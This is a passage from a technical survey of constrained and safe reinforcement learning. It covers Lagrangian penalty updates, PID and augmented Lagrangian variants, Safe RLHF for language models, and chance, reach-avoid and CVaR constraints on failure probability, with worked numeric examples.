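The formula for the slope assumes that the policy is already optimal for the current multiplier, which is rarely true during training. If the multiplier jumps from 20 to 50, the robot may need thousands of outings to learn the long route. Until it does, the measured risk stays near 0.10 and the rule keeps raising the multiplier, even though 50 was already enough.

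Convergence proofs avoid this by requiring the multiplier to move ever more slowly relative to the policy. Tessler and colleagues require the step sizes for each to sum to infinity, so that neither stalls too early, and the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum, so that noise dies out. They also require the ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's step to shrink to zero. Steps of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy at update k satisfy all three conditions. By update 100,000, the policy's steps are 100 times as large as the multiplier's. The policy then learns under a nearly constant penalty, and each change to the multiplier is based on a policy that has nearly finished learning.

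Under these conditions and some technical ones, Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a feasible policy, provided that every local minimum of the expected cost is feasible. This last condition means that a learner minimizing only cost could not get stuck above the limit. The theorem does not guarantee the highest return among feasible policies. It also does not cover the policies used during training, and Stooke and colleagues note that a slow multiplier may allow many policies that violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

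### A rover among the rocks

Tessler and colleagues tested their algorithm, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, on a grid in which a Mars rover travels from the top-left corner to a goal in the top-right corner. Shorter paths pass more rocks. The rover moves in the chosen direction 95 percent of the time and at random otherwise. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and hitting a rock ends the episode with a penalty of λ. The probability of crashing must not exceed a threshold, so this is a failure-state problem like the prospecting robot's.

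The multiplier started at 0.6, equal to the reward lost over 60 steps ignoring discounting, and its step size was 0.000025. Since measured risk can exceed the limit by at most 1, raising the multiplier from 0.6 to 0.7 would take at least 4,000 updates.

The algorithm has a third, even faster learner called a critic, which estimates the future penalized return from each state. The critic speeds up learning because the policy no longer has to rely on the outcomes of whole episodes, but the critic needs a discounted penalty, which undercounts late crashes. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the critic and the policy on the discounted penalty and adjust λ using the actual crash frequency. Geibel and Wysotzki had used the same split in their second grid experiment. This split has a guarantee only if policies that locally minimize the discounted penalty also meet the true limit.

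Under both limits tested, 0.5 and 0.01, the algorithm learned faster and more steadily than a version that optimized the Lagrangian directly from complete episodes. Each test of a policy ran for 1,024 episodes. A policy with a true risk of 0.01 would crash in about 10 of them, give or take 3, so the test could hardly distinguish it from one with a risk of 0.013.

On the six walking and swimming robots, the adaptive penalty weight gave mixed results. The half-cheetah earned 1,547, compared with −0.4 under the fixed weight of 0.1, but it used 26.7 percent torque and was one of three robots that finished slightly over the 25 percent limit. The two-legged walker did worst. With no penalty, it used 24.6 percent and earned 3,364, so the limit should have barely reduced its return, yet with the adaptive weight it earned only 592. Possibly the penalty rose early in training and the policy settled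 into a poor gait.

### How PPO-Lagrangian became a standard baseline

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a widely used learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. It works with advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior in the same state. PPO-Lagrangian estimates one advantage for reward and another for cost, and trains the policy on

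(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier λ from causing huge policy updates. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the SafePO software library, gives an example with a cost limit of 25, a measured cost of 50, a starting λ of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. Under the plain update rule, λ rises to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876, which raises the weight on cost from 0.1 percent to about 47 percent in one update.

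This simplicity helped the method spread. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it requires relatively small code changes, and credits Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, with popularizing it. Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or beat constrained policy optimization on Safety Gym in 2019. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, found Lagrangian methods generally the safest, although they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov write that Lagrangian methods dominate safe reinforcement learning that doesn't use a learned model of the environment.

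Success on these benchmarks does not show that the probability of failure is low. A Safety Gym episode runs for 1,000 steps even if the robot touches a hazard, and the usual limit of 25 applies to the average total cost. On a car task in *Saute RL* (2022), a Lagrangian method's cost during training averaged 16.65, but the 90th percentile was 51. *SHAPO* (2026) likewise reports that existing methods reduced the average cost on two walking tasks but did not consistently reduce the cost of the worst episodes.

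Lagrangian methods also struggle with strict limits. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the Safety Gym limit from 25 to 0, and the Lagrangian methods became unstable and could not earn a reasonable reward. *SafeDreamer* (2023) attributes poor results at low limits to errors in the critic's estimates. The update rule adds to the difficulty when the limit is exactly zero, because measured cost can't fall below zero and so λ can rise but never fall.

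### Why the price overshoots

As long as λ stays above zero, the update rule adds up every past violation, subtracts every past margin, and multiplies the total by η. Control engineers call this integral control. Stooke and colleagues used methods from control engineering to explain why cost often swings above and below the limit during training.

Suppose the cost limit is 25. At each update, learning for reward raises the cost by 10, and each unit of λ lowers it by 10, so the two balance at λ = 1. Training begins with λ = 1 and a cost of 35, and the step size is 0.02. The table compares the plain rule with a version that has an extra term, which adds 0.05 times the current excess to λ.

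| Update | Cost, plain rule | λ, plain rule | Cost, extra term | λ, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 1.00 | 35.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 33.0 | 1.20 | 28.0 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 29.4 | 1.36 | 23.9 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 24.9 | 1.45 | 22.1 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 20.5 | 1.45 | 21.7 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 16.9 | 1.36 | 22.2 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 15.0 | 1.19 | 23.0 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 15.0 | 0.99 | 23.8 | 0.92 |

Under the plain rule, λ rises for as long as the cost is above the limit of 25, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. λ is then well above its balance point of 1, so the cost keeps falling and reaches its low of 15 when λ is back to 1. λ continues to fall until the cost has climbed back to 25, and the cost then overshoots to 35 again. λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, the same pattern that Stooke and colleagues observed while training a simulated four-legged robot.

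The extra term is proportional control. It raises the price immediately when the cost is far above the limit and withdraws the increase as the cost comes down. A third term, derivative control, raises the price when the cost is increasing, even if it is still below the limit. The full rule is

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The three constants set the strengths of the proportional, integral and derivative terms, which give PID control its name. The integral term is still needed because the other two vanish once the cost is steady at the limit, and keeping it there requires a nonzero multiplier.

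Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, with the plain rule in most Safety Gym environments. Raising K_I removed the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and returns fell. Adding the proportional term reduced violations while keeping returns high across a wide range of K_I. The derivative term prevented overshoot.

*Saute RL* reports, by contrast, that PID control did not perform significantly differently from a plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On the car task, PID control had a lower average cost (13.72 against 16.65) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

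### Does the automatic price match the best fixed one?

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared automatic updates with fixed penalties on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They first trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs for each value. Return and cost both fell as λ rose, except over small ranges of λ on two tasks, where return rose slightly.

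Plotting return against cost gives a curve whose slope is the return gained per unit of extra permitted cost. In a task where a robot circles an area, return rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and barely rose beyond it. In a button-pressing task, the slope was roughly constant. For a hopping robot, return rose steeply up to a cost of 25, more slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again. A cost limit of 25 can therefore be much more restrictive in one task than in another.

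Spoor and colleagues then chose the best fixed λ for each of two cost limits per task and compared it with the plain update rule and PID control, making 16 comparisons in total. The plain rule's average cost met the limit in 12 comparisons, and the fixed λ and PID control each met it in 9. Among the methods that met the limit, the plain rule had the highest average return in 7 comparisons, PID control in 6 and the fixed λ in 2. No method met the limit in the remaining comparison.

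On this evidence, automatic updates usually do at least as well as a carefully chosen fixed penalty, and they avoid the 250 training runs per task used to choose it. But the fixed values were an imperfect standard, because in the circling task with a limit of 25, the chosen λ gave a cost of only 4.75 and left most of the allowance unused. PID control was tested with only one setting, which had no derivative term. On a navigation task with a limit of 10, its average cost was 27.5.

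Individual runs also varied widely. For the ant robot with a limit of 400, the plain rule had an average cost of 323 with a standard deviation of 163, so some runs may have broken the limit even though the average met it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether users should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

With automatic updates, the user no longer chooses a fixed penalty but must still choose the multiplier's starting value and step size. The *Lagrangian Methods* page in the documentation for OmniSafe, another library, warns that a large value for either can lead to low reward, while a small value can lead to violations.

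### Remedies from 2026

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) replaces PID control with active disturbance rejection control. Instead of a fixed limit, the method uses a target that starts at the current cost and declines smoothly to the limit, so that λ does not shoot up when an untrained policy is far from safe. An estimator tracks changes in cost that the multiplier does not explain, such as those from noise and policy updates, and the next value of λ compensates for them. The plain rule and PID control are special cases of this design.

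The reported reductions reach 74 percent in the violation rate, 89 percent in the size of violations and 67 percent in average cost. These figures match the results for PPO on a simulated race-car task, where the violation rate during training fell from 79.25 percent with PID control to 20.43 percent at the best of three settings of one control constant. At the worst setting, the rate was 69.98 percent. In the main comparison, over five runs, the rate on that task fell from 72 to 47 percent with PPO, but only from 73 to 71 percent with TD3, another learning algorithm. The improvement can persist after training. On a swimming task, PPO's final violation rate fell from 28 to 14 percent, with about 2 percent less reward.

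Another remedy changes the penalty's shape. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with diffusion policies, which start from a random action and refine it in steps. Such a policy can represent two good options, such as passing a rock on the left or on the right, whereas the usual bell-curve policy centers on a single action. But the refinement follows the slopes of the Lagrangian, which are irregular early in training because the estimates of return and cost are poor. Swings in λ distort the slopes further.

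Their solution is an augmented Lagrangian, an idea from the optimization literature of the 1960s. If an action's expected cost exceeds the limit by x, the ordinary penalty is λx. The augmented penalty is

([λ + κx]₊² − λ²) / 2κ

where κ sets the strength of the extra curvature and []₊ replaces negative values with zero. With λ = 1 and κ = 0.5, an action 4 over the limit has a penalty of 8 instead of 4. An action 4 under the limit receives a credit of 1 instead of 4, so there is less to gain from excessive caution. The penalty grows more steeply as the excess grows, which damps oscillation much as proportional control does.

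At the limit, x is zero and the extra term vanishes, so the augmented form can leave a constrained optimum unchanged. Cheng and colleagues also state that the whole distribution of actions stays the same at the optimal λ. That seems too strong, since the extra term changes the penalty for any action whose expected cost is above or below the limit. In experiments, they report competitive returns and consistently fewer violations than earlier methods. Latyshev and colleagues also use an augmented Lagrangian, with a cost limit of only 0.1 and a curvature that grows during training.

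A policy tends to become unsafe again soon after it meets the limit, because λ then falls and the reward dominates. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses this with a safety-guiding policy constraint, which adds a second source of pressure that acts on individual actions.

During each policy update, the algorithm checks whether the critic's predicted cost for the policy's action in a sampled state exceeds the limit. If it does, the algorithm tries a set of small random changes to the action and picks the one that best combines a small change with a low predicted violation. Training then pulls the policy toward that safer action. The pull stops when the predicted cost is within the limit, but its own multiplier keeps its value, so the pull can resume at full strength if the cost exceeds the limit again. The procedure affects only training and does not replace the actions the robot takes.

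Liu and colleagues report far fewer violations and smaller swings in cost on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with similar or better returns. However, the guidance depends on the critic's accuracy. They use recently measured costs to correct the critic's average error, but they call this a heuristic, and it can't fix errors that differ from state to state.

### Helpfulness and harm in language models

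Developers also use Lagrangian methods to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score becomes the reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits this score in two. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and labeled each one as safe or unsafe. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

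Dai and colleagues first write the goal as maximizing helpfulness while every response has a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every response, they replace it with a limit on the average:

average cost score + d ≤ 0

They then train the language model with PPO and adjust λ as the average cost changes. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this method PPO-Lagrangian.

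The constraint limits the average score, not the probability of a harmful response. If nine harmless responses each score −3 and one harmful response scores +10, the average is −1.7, which meets the limit with d = 0 even though one response in ten is harmful. Raising d makes the limit stricter and should reduce harmful responses, but no value of d corresponds to a particular probability. Assigning a cost of 1 to harmful responses and 0 to harmless ones would make the average equal the probability, as in the failure-state construction. Even then, the limit would apply to the cost model's judgments, and the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all rounds classified about 86 percent of responses correctly.

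They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds, adding prompts designed to provoke harmful responses from the second round on. Human annotators judged 53.08 percent of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent after the third round. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. The 2.45 percent was measured on one set of prompts and was not a limit set in advance.

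Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the adaptive multiplier still outperformed them in evaluations by the language model GPT-4. The multiplier's advantage came from easing the penalty once the average cost was low enough, so that training could return to helpfulness.

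Later work has changed both the penalty and the guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds a high-confidence requirement. That confidence refers to whether training has produced a model that meets the constraint, not to the chance that the model's next response is harmful.

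## Limiting the probability of failure itself, not an expected cost

A robot that spends 25 steps of every 1,000-step episode in a hazard meets the usual Safety Gym limit, which applies to the average number of unsafe steps. Yet it never completes a safe episode, so its risk is 100 percent. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that an expected-cost constraint can accept violations in every episode, which makes it a poor fit for driving, where even one collision is unacceptable. They constrain the probability that the whole episode is safe:

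P(s₀, s₁, …, s_T are all safe) ≥ 1 − δ

The steps run from 0 to T, so an episode has T + 1 of them.

Discounting loosens an expected-cost constraint further, because later failures count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 200 counts only about 13% as much as one at step 0.

A chance constraint also ignores how long a violation lasts. If two policies each enter a hazard in 4 percent of episodes, both satisfy a 5 percent limit, even if one leaves after a single step and the other stays for 20. When harm builds up with exposure, as in an overheating motor, the average number of unsafe steps may be closer to what the user cares about. A chance constraint is best suited to problems where the first violation causes most of the damage.

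### From unsafe steps to unsafe episodes

An expected-cost constraint can still guarantee a chance constraint if its limit is strict enough. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. In a safe episode N is 0, and in any other episode it is at least 1. A signal that equals 1 for a failed episode and 0 for a safe one is therefore never larger than N. Averaging both over many episodes gives

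ρ(π) ≤ E[N]

The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So if the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the risk is at most δ too. A designer can therefore use any algorithm for expected costs, including the Lagrangian methods, by assigning a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and setting the limit to δ.

The conversion makes the limit very strict. With 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the policy may average only 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, or one unsafe step every 20 episodes. A policy that fails in 4 percent of episodes and then stays unsafe for 20 steps averages 0.8 unsafe steps per episode. That is 16 times the allowed average, even though its probability of failure is below the 5 percent threshold. To meet the stricter limit, it would have to fail in no more than 0.25 percent of episodes. The conversion is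 exact only when each failed episode contains exactly one unsafe step.

Chen and colleagues bound the return that a learner gives up by using the conversion. They start from the fact that N can't exceed T + 1, so a policy with a risk of at most δ averages at most δ(T + 1) unsafe steps. In the example, an average of 0.05 or less is enough to guarantee the chance constraint, while every policy that satisfies the constraint averages 5 or less. If P̂ is the best return under the strict limit and P* is the best return under the chance constraint, then

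P̂ ≤ P* ≤ P̂ + λ̂ δT/(T + 1)

The multiplier λ̂ is the rate at which the maximum return rises, at the strict limit, as the allowed fraction of unsafe steps increases. Going from 0.05 to 5 unsafe steps in 100 raises that fraction by 0.0495. Each equal increase adds no more return than the one before, so the looser limit can raise the return by at most 0.0495λ̂. If λ̂ is 20, the conversion lowers the return by at most 0.99.

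This is an upper bound, and the actual loss may be zero. The proof also assumes that the learner can represent every randomized policy, which a neural network can only approximate. At δ = 0 the constraints are the same, since they all forbid any unsafe step. But the bound may not shrink steadily as δ falls, because a tighter limit usually has a higher shadow price. In two navigation experiments by Chen and colleagues, the bound narrowed at higher safety levels when the policy was flexible, but had no clear trend with a simpler policy in a task with one large obstacle.

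Discounting also weakens the conversion. Mestres and colleagues prove that if both the cost and the allowance are discounted, the guaranteed limit on risk rises from δ to κδ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the steps of the episode. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, κ is about 1.7, so a nominal limit of 0.05 guarantees only that the risk is at most about 0.086. With 500 steps, κ is about 30, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Dividing the allowance by κ restores the guarantee but makes the constraint even stricter.

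### When risk is an expected cost and when it isn't

Geibel and Wysotzki express risk exactly as an expected cost, while Chen and colleagues treat the chance constraint as a different kind of problem. The two views seem to conflict because they differ in what the state records and how often the learner counts a failure as a cost.

Geibel and Wysotzki end the episode at the first failure, so they count it only once. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the robot can drive through a hazard and out again, and its state afterward may be identical to that of a robot that never entered. A cost that depends only on the current state and action must therefore count every unsafe step, unless the state includes the extra bit that Chow and colleagues use to record a first violation.

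The extra bit also changes which policies are available. Chen and colleagues consider policies that observe only the physical state. A policy that also observes the bit can detect that the episode has already failed and may then drive recklessly, because further violations don't raise the probability of failure. A designer who cares about later violations would need a second constraint, such as a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

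One bit is not enough if failure means that a total cost exceeds some amount, such as three units of damage. Lu and Yi show that the state must then include the remaining budget. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability of overrunning the budget from state s at time h with b units left. For a policy that takes action a there,

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − cost of a, h + 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and q is 1 once the budget is negative. Suppose the robot has one unit left and takes a rough track that uses it up. The track leads with equal chance to smooth ground, where the probability of further damage is 0.02, or to boulders, where it is 0.10. The probability of overrunning the budget is then 0.06. With two units left, the same track might carry almost no risk.

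The table of probabilities grows quickly, reaching 10 million entries with 1,000 states, 100 budget levels and 100 time steps. Lu and Yi keep it finite by rounding the starting budget down and each cost up. Rounding this way can't cause a violation to be missed, but it can rule out a policy whose total cost often falls just below the limit.

A larger table does not necessarily require more data. The learner is uncertain only about how the physical state changes, since updating the budget is simple subtraction, and it can reuse the same observations at every budget level. For |S| states and |A| actions, Lu and Yi prove that the number of observed transitions needed grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

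|S||A| × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)m²)]

where ε is the acceptable loss of return and m is a safety margin below δ. Their lower bound has the same form, so no algorithm can do much better in general. The first term has the same form as for learning without a constraint. The second is the cost of certifying safety near the limit, and halving the margin quadruples it. These results assume that each action has only a few possible outcomes and that a solver can find a nearly optimal policy among those certified as safe. Lu and Yi do not show that such a solver would be fast.

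### The gradient of the safety probability

Most modern algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ. The standard formula for this gradient applies to expected sums of rewards, so researchers who wanted to constrain the safety probability replaced that probability with a lower bound or approximated its gradient. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain later derived an explicit formula for the gradient of the safety probability in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

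The derivation is short. Let G be 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 if it is not. The safety probability is the sum, over every possible path, of the path's probability times G. Each path's probability is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The transition terms drop out, leaving

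∇P(safe) = E[G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

A learner can estimate the right-hand side by running episodes, without knowing the transition probabilities.

Suppose the prospecting robot takes the short route past the ravine with probability 0.4 and the long route with probability 0.6. The short route is safe with probability 0.90 and the long route with probability 0.99, so the robot's overall safety probability is 0.954. Moving one percentage point of probability from the long route to the short one lowers the safety probability by 0.0009, a slope of −0.09. In the formula, the derivative of the log probability is 1/0.4 for the short route and −1/0.6 for the long one. The expectation is 0.4 × 0.90/0.4 − 0.6 × 0.99/0.6 = 0.90 − 0.99, which is also −0.09.

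Mestres and colleagues obtain gradients for a broad class of constraints, including this one, from a likelihood-ratio identity that they trace to a 1990 paper by P. W. Glynn.

Estimates from this formula are noisy. A reward gradient credits each action only with the rewards that come after it, whereas here every action gets the outcome of the whole episode. If the robot falls at the last of 100 steps, G is 0 and the episode contributes nothing to the estimate. In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues split G at each step into two factors: whether the robot has been safe so far, and whether it stays safe from then on. The past is already known at step t, so they replace the future factor with its probability:

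∇P(safe) = E[Σₜ (1 if safe through step t, else 0) × P(safe after t | sₜ, aₜ) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

If the robot drives safely for 40 steps, chooses an action that leaves it a 0.9 chance of staying safe, and falls at step 60, the original formula gives every action in the episode a weight of 0. The new formula gives the action at step 40 a weight of 0.9 and gives zero weight only to actions after the fall. Over repeated visits to the same situation, the original weight is either 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.09, while the new weight stays at 0.9.

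Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of the new weights has a lower variance. Their proof omits the factor ∇ log π, so, as they acknowledge, it offers only an intuition for why the full gradient would also have a lower variance. The learner must also estimate the probability of staying safe, and errors in that estimate bias the gradient. In a navigation task, they estimated this probability using a curve with two learned parameters that rises toward 1 with distance from the nearest obstacle.

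Another standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from G, which the formula of Mestres and colleagues allows. When 95 percent of episodes are safe, the weights are 1 for each safe episode and 0 for each failure, so the rare failures, which carry the most information, add nothing to the gradient estimate. Subtracting 0.95 changes the weights to 0.05 and −0.95. The expected gradient stays the same, but the average squared weight falls from 0.95 to 0.0475.

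### Navigation, a lunar lander and Safety Gym

Chen and colleagues combine the new gradients with either a fixed penalty weight or a multiplier that adjusts during training. In their navigation task, a robot crosses a square map with five obstacles. With δ = 0.05, both gradient estimates led to a safety probability of about 0.95, averaged over training. The multiplier settled at about 20 with the original estimate and about 10 with the lower-variance one. Two estimates of the same gradient should lead to the same multiplier, so one of the runs may not have converged, or the learned safety curve may have changed the solution.

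They also trained policies with a range of fixed weights and tested each on 500 episodes. At the same measured level of safety, policies trained on the safety probability generally earned higher returns than those trained on the number of safe steps. A second task, with one obstacle and a simpler policy, gave the same result. Comparing policies at equal measured safety is the most convincing comparison in the paper because it does not depend on how the limits were set.

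The second experiment uses a simulated lunar lander that must keep its speed below 0.9 throughout an episode of up to 1,000 steps, with a probability of at least 95 percent. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested every policy on 200 episodes. Without a constraint, the lander solved the task and was safe in 84.3 percent of episodes. A constraint on the expected number of safe steps raised this to 89.0 percent. The chance constraint raised it to 93.3 percent with the original gradient estimate and 95.3 percent with the lower-variance one, which was the only method to meet the requirement. Training with the original estimate gave about the same return as the constraint on expected safe steps, and the lower-variance estimate came close to the unconstrained return.

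It is unclear whether the constraints on the lander were comparable. Chen and colleagues report a level of 95 percent for both formulations, but for the expected-cost constraint this could mean either of two limits:

- If at least 95 percent of steps had to be safe on average, the limit allowed 50 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. The unconstrained lander would already have met it if its failed episodes were unsafe for less than about a third of the time, so the constraint may have had little effect.
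- If the limit came from the union bound, it allowed only 0.05 unsafe steps per episode. A lander that fails in 11 percent of episodes has at least 0.11 unsafe steps on average, so training missed the limit by a factor of two or more.

The methods had different safety requirements under the looser limit. Under the stricter one, the expected-cost method failed to meet its constraint, so the result doesn't show that the constraint was too cautious. The theorem about lost return can't explain the gap in either case because it compares the best policies that satisfy each constraint.

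The third experiment uses two Safety Gym tasks in which a simulated point robot and a car drive to goals among hazards. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

| Task | Constraint | Return | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | None | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 |
| Point | Expected cost | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 |
| Point | Chance | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 |
| Car | None | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
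| Car | Expected cost | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| Car | Chance | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

On the car task, the chance-constrained method achieved nearly double the return of the expected-cost method, and its safety was much more consistent. On the point task, the difference in return was small compared with the spread. The paper does not report the constraint levels for these tasks. The expected-cost method used a different learning algorithm, DDPG, so the constraint was not the only difference between the methods.

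The safety column may not measure the probability of a safe episode. Each method produced ten policies, each evaluated five times, for a total of 50 evaluations. If each evaluation was one episode, the percentage of safe episodes would be a multiple of 2, but none of the six figures is. The figures may instead be the percentage of safe steps. In that case, 99.06 percent would mean an average of about nine unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the chance constraint.

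### The problem of an all-or-nothing signal

One argument for expected-cost constraints is that a signal of 0 or 1 per episode gives the learner too little information. It does not distinguish narrowly avoiding failure from staying far from it, or a brief violation from a long one. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a cost that only marks states as safe or unsafe lacks informative gradients. They recommend graded costs, though these may rule out some safe states. Mestres and colleagues found that the all-or-nothing constraint tended to stall learning, so they trained their robots with a smoothed version of the union-bound cost.

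The difficulty grows as the limit gets smaller. From 1,000 episodes, a learner can estimate a risk of 0.05 with a typical error of about 14 percent of its value. For a risk of 0.001, the typical error is as large as the risk, and more than a third of 1,000-episode batches contain no failures. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) identify this instability as the main weakness of methods that count failures. The lower-variance gradient helps by using the safe part of a failed episode, but it requires the probability of staying safe, which the learner still has to estimate from the same rare failures.

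### Certificates for reaching a goal safely

A robot that never moves can satisfy a limit on failure without doing anything useful. A reach-avoid requirement rules this out because the robot must reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting workers. The vehicle must minimize battery use while keeping the probability of success at or above p.

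One method uses a reach-avoid probability certificate, which is a function that never exceeds the probability of success. The simplest one is 1 at the goal, 0 in unsafe states, and elsewhere γ times the expected value at the next state. A success after T steps contributes γᵀ, which is less than 1, so the total can't exceed the probability of success. If the certificate is at least p at the starting state, the policy succeeds with probability at least p, as required. However, the learner gets no information until it reaches the goal.

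Pan and colleagues therefore add a function g that can vary with, for example, the distance to the goal. Their value V is −M at the goal and M in unsafe states, where M is any positive number. Elsewhere it is

V(x) = min{g(x), γ × expected V at the next state}

with g positive everywhere except at the goal. They prove that if V(x) is negative, the probability of success from x is at least −V(x)/M. Paths that never succeed can't make V negative, so they can't inflate the certificate. With the same number of training iterations, and with the correction for discounting described below in both versions, this change raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 32 to 94 percent for a hopping robot and from 45 to 78 percent in a navigation task.

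Discounting makes the certificate too low for long tasks. If a robot always reaches its goal at step 100 and γ = 0.99, the certificate guarantees a success probability of only 0.37. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of γᵀ over successful runs. In this example, the corrected value is 1, the true probability. In other cases it can exceed the true probability, so the algorithm optimizes an estimate rather than a certificate.

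The experiments set p = 0.5, far below what most safety applications would need, and the trained policies often exceeded it by a wide margin. Pan and colleagues attribute the margin to updates that reduce cost and raise the success probability together. In practice, p acted more like a tuning parameter than a binding limit. On the hopping task, which had noisy actions, values of p from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave high success rates at moderate cost, while values of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply for little gain in success.

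### Limits on the worst episodes

Another compromise is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines conditional value at risk (CVaR) as the expected cost within a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. If that fraction is δ and the average cost within it is at most a limit ℓ, then the probability that an episode costs more than ℓ is at most δ. If that probability were greater than δ, every episode in the worst fraction would cost more than ℓ, and so would their average.

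Unlike a chance constraint, a CVaR constraint depends on how large the violations are. With 1,000 episodes, a cost limit of 25 and δ = 0.05, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 50 episodes. If 40 episodes have a cost of 30 and the rest have a cost of 0, CVaR is 24 and the policy satisfies the constraint. If those 40 episodes have a cost of 100 instead, CVaR is 80 and the policy violates the constraint, although the probability of exceeding the limit is 4 percent in both cases.

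A limit on CVaR is also stricter than the same limit on the average cost. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses the fact that, for costs that can't be negative, CVaR is at most the expected cost divided by δ. With δ = 0.05, limiting the average cost to 25 ensures only that the worst 5 percent of episodes average 500 or less. Because the average cost of the worst episodes is never below the overall average, CVaR also gives the learner at least as strong a signal of a violation as the average does.

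CVaR gives no extra information if the cost can only be 0 or 1. With a risk of 0.04 and δ = 0.05, 40 of the worst 50 episodes out of 1,000 are failures, so CVaR is 0.8. As long as the risk is no more than δ, CVaR equals the risk divided by δ, so limiting CVaR amounts to limiting the risk. CVaR is more informative with a graded measure of danger, such as speed or distance to an obstacle. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies its CVaR constraint to the robot's velocity because its navigation constraint is either violated or not.

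Estimates of CVaR are fragile too when δ is small. With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.001, the estimate depends on a single episode. Tangri and Calliess use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost instead, which they can estimate from every episode. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with μ below ℓ,

P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

For δ = 0.05, the limit must be at least 4.36 standard deviations above the mean cost. A policy with an average cost of 10 and a limit of 25 therefore needs a standard deviation of 3.44 or less. Every policy that passes this test also passes the CVaR test, and every policy that passes the CVaR test meets the chance constraint. The extra caution excludes some policies that are safe enough and might earn more, but the method was the only one that reliably met the chance constraint during training in all three test environments. Its advantage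 depends on costs that vary from episode to episode, because when the cost can only be 0 or 1, the bound from the inequality equals the risk itself.

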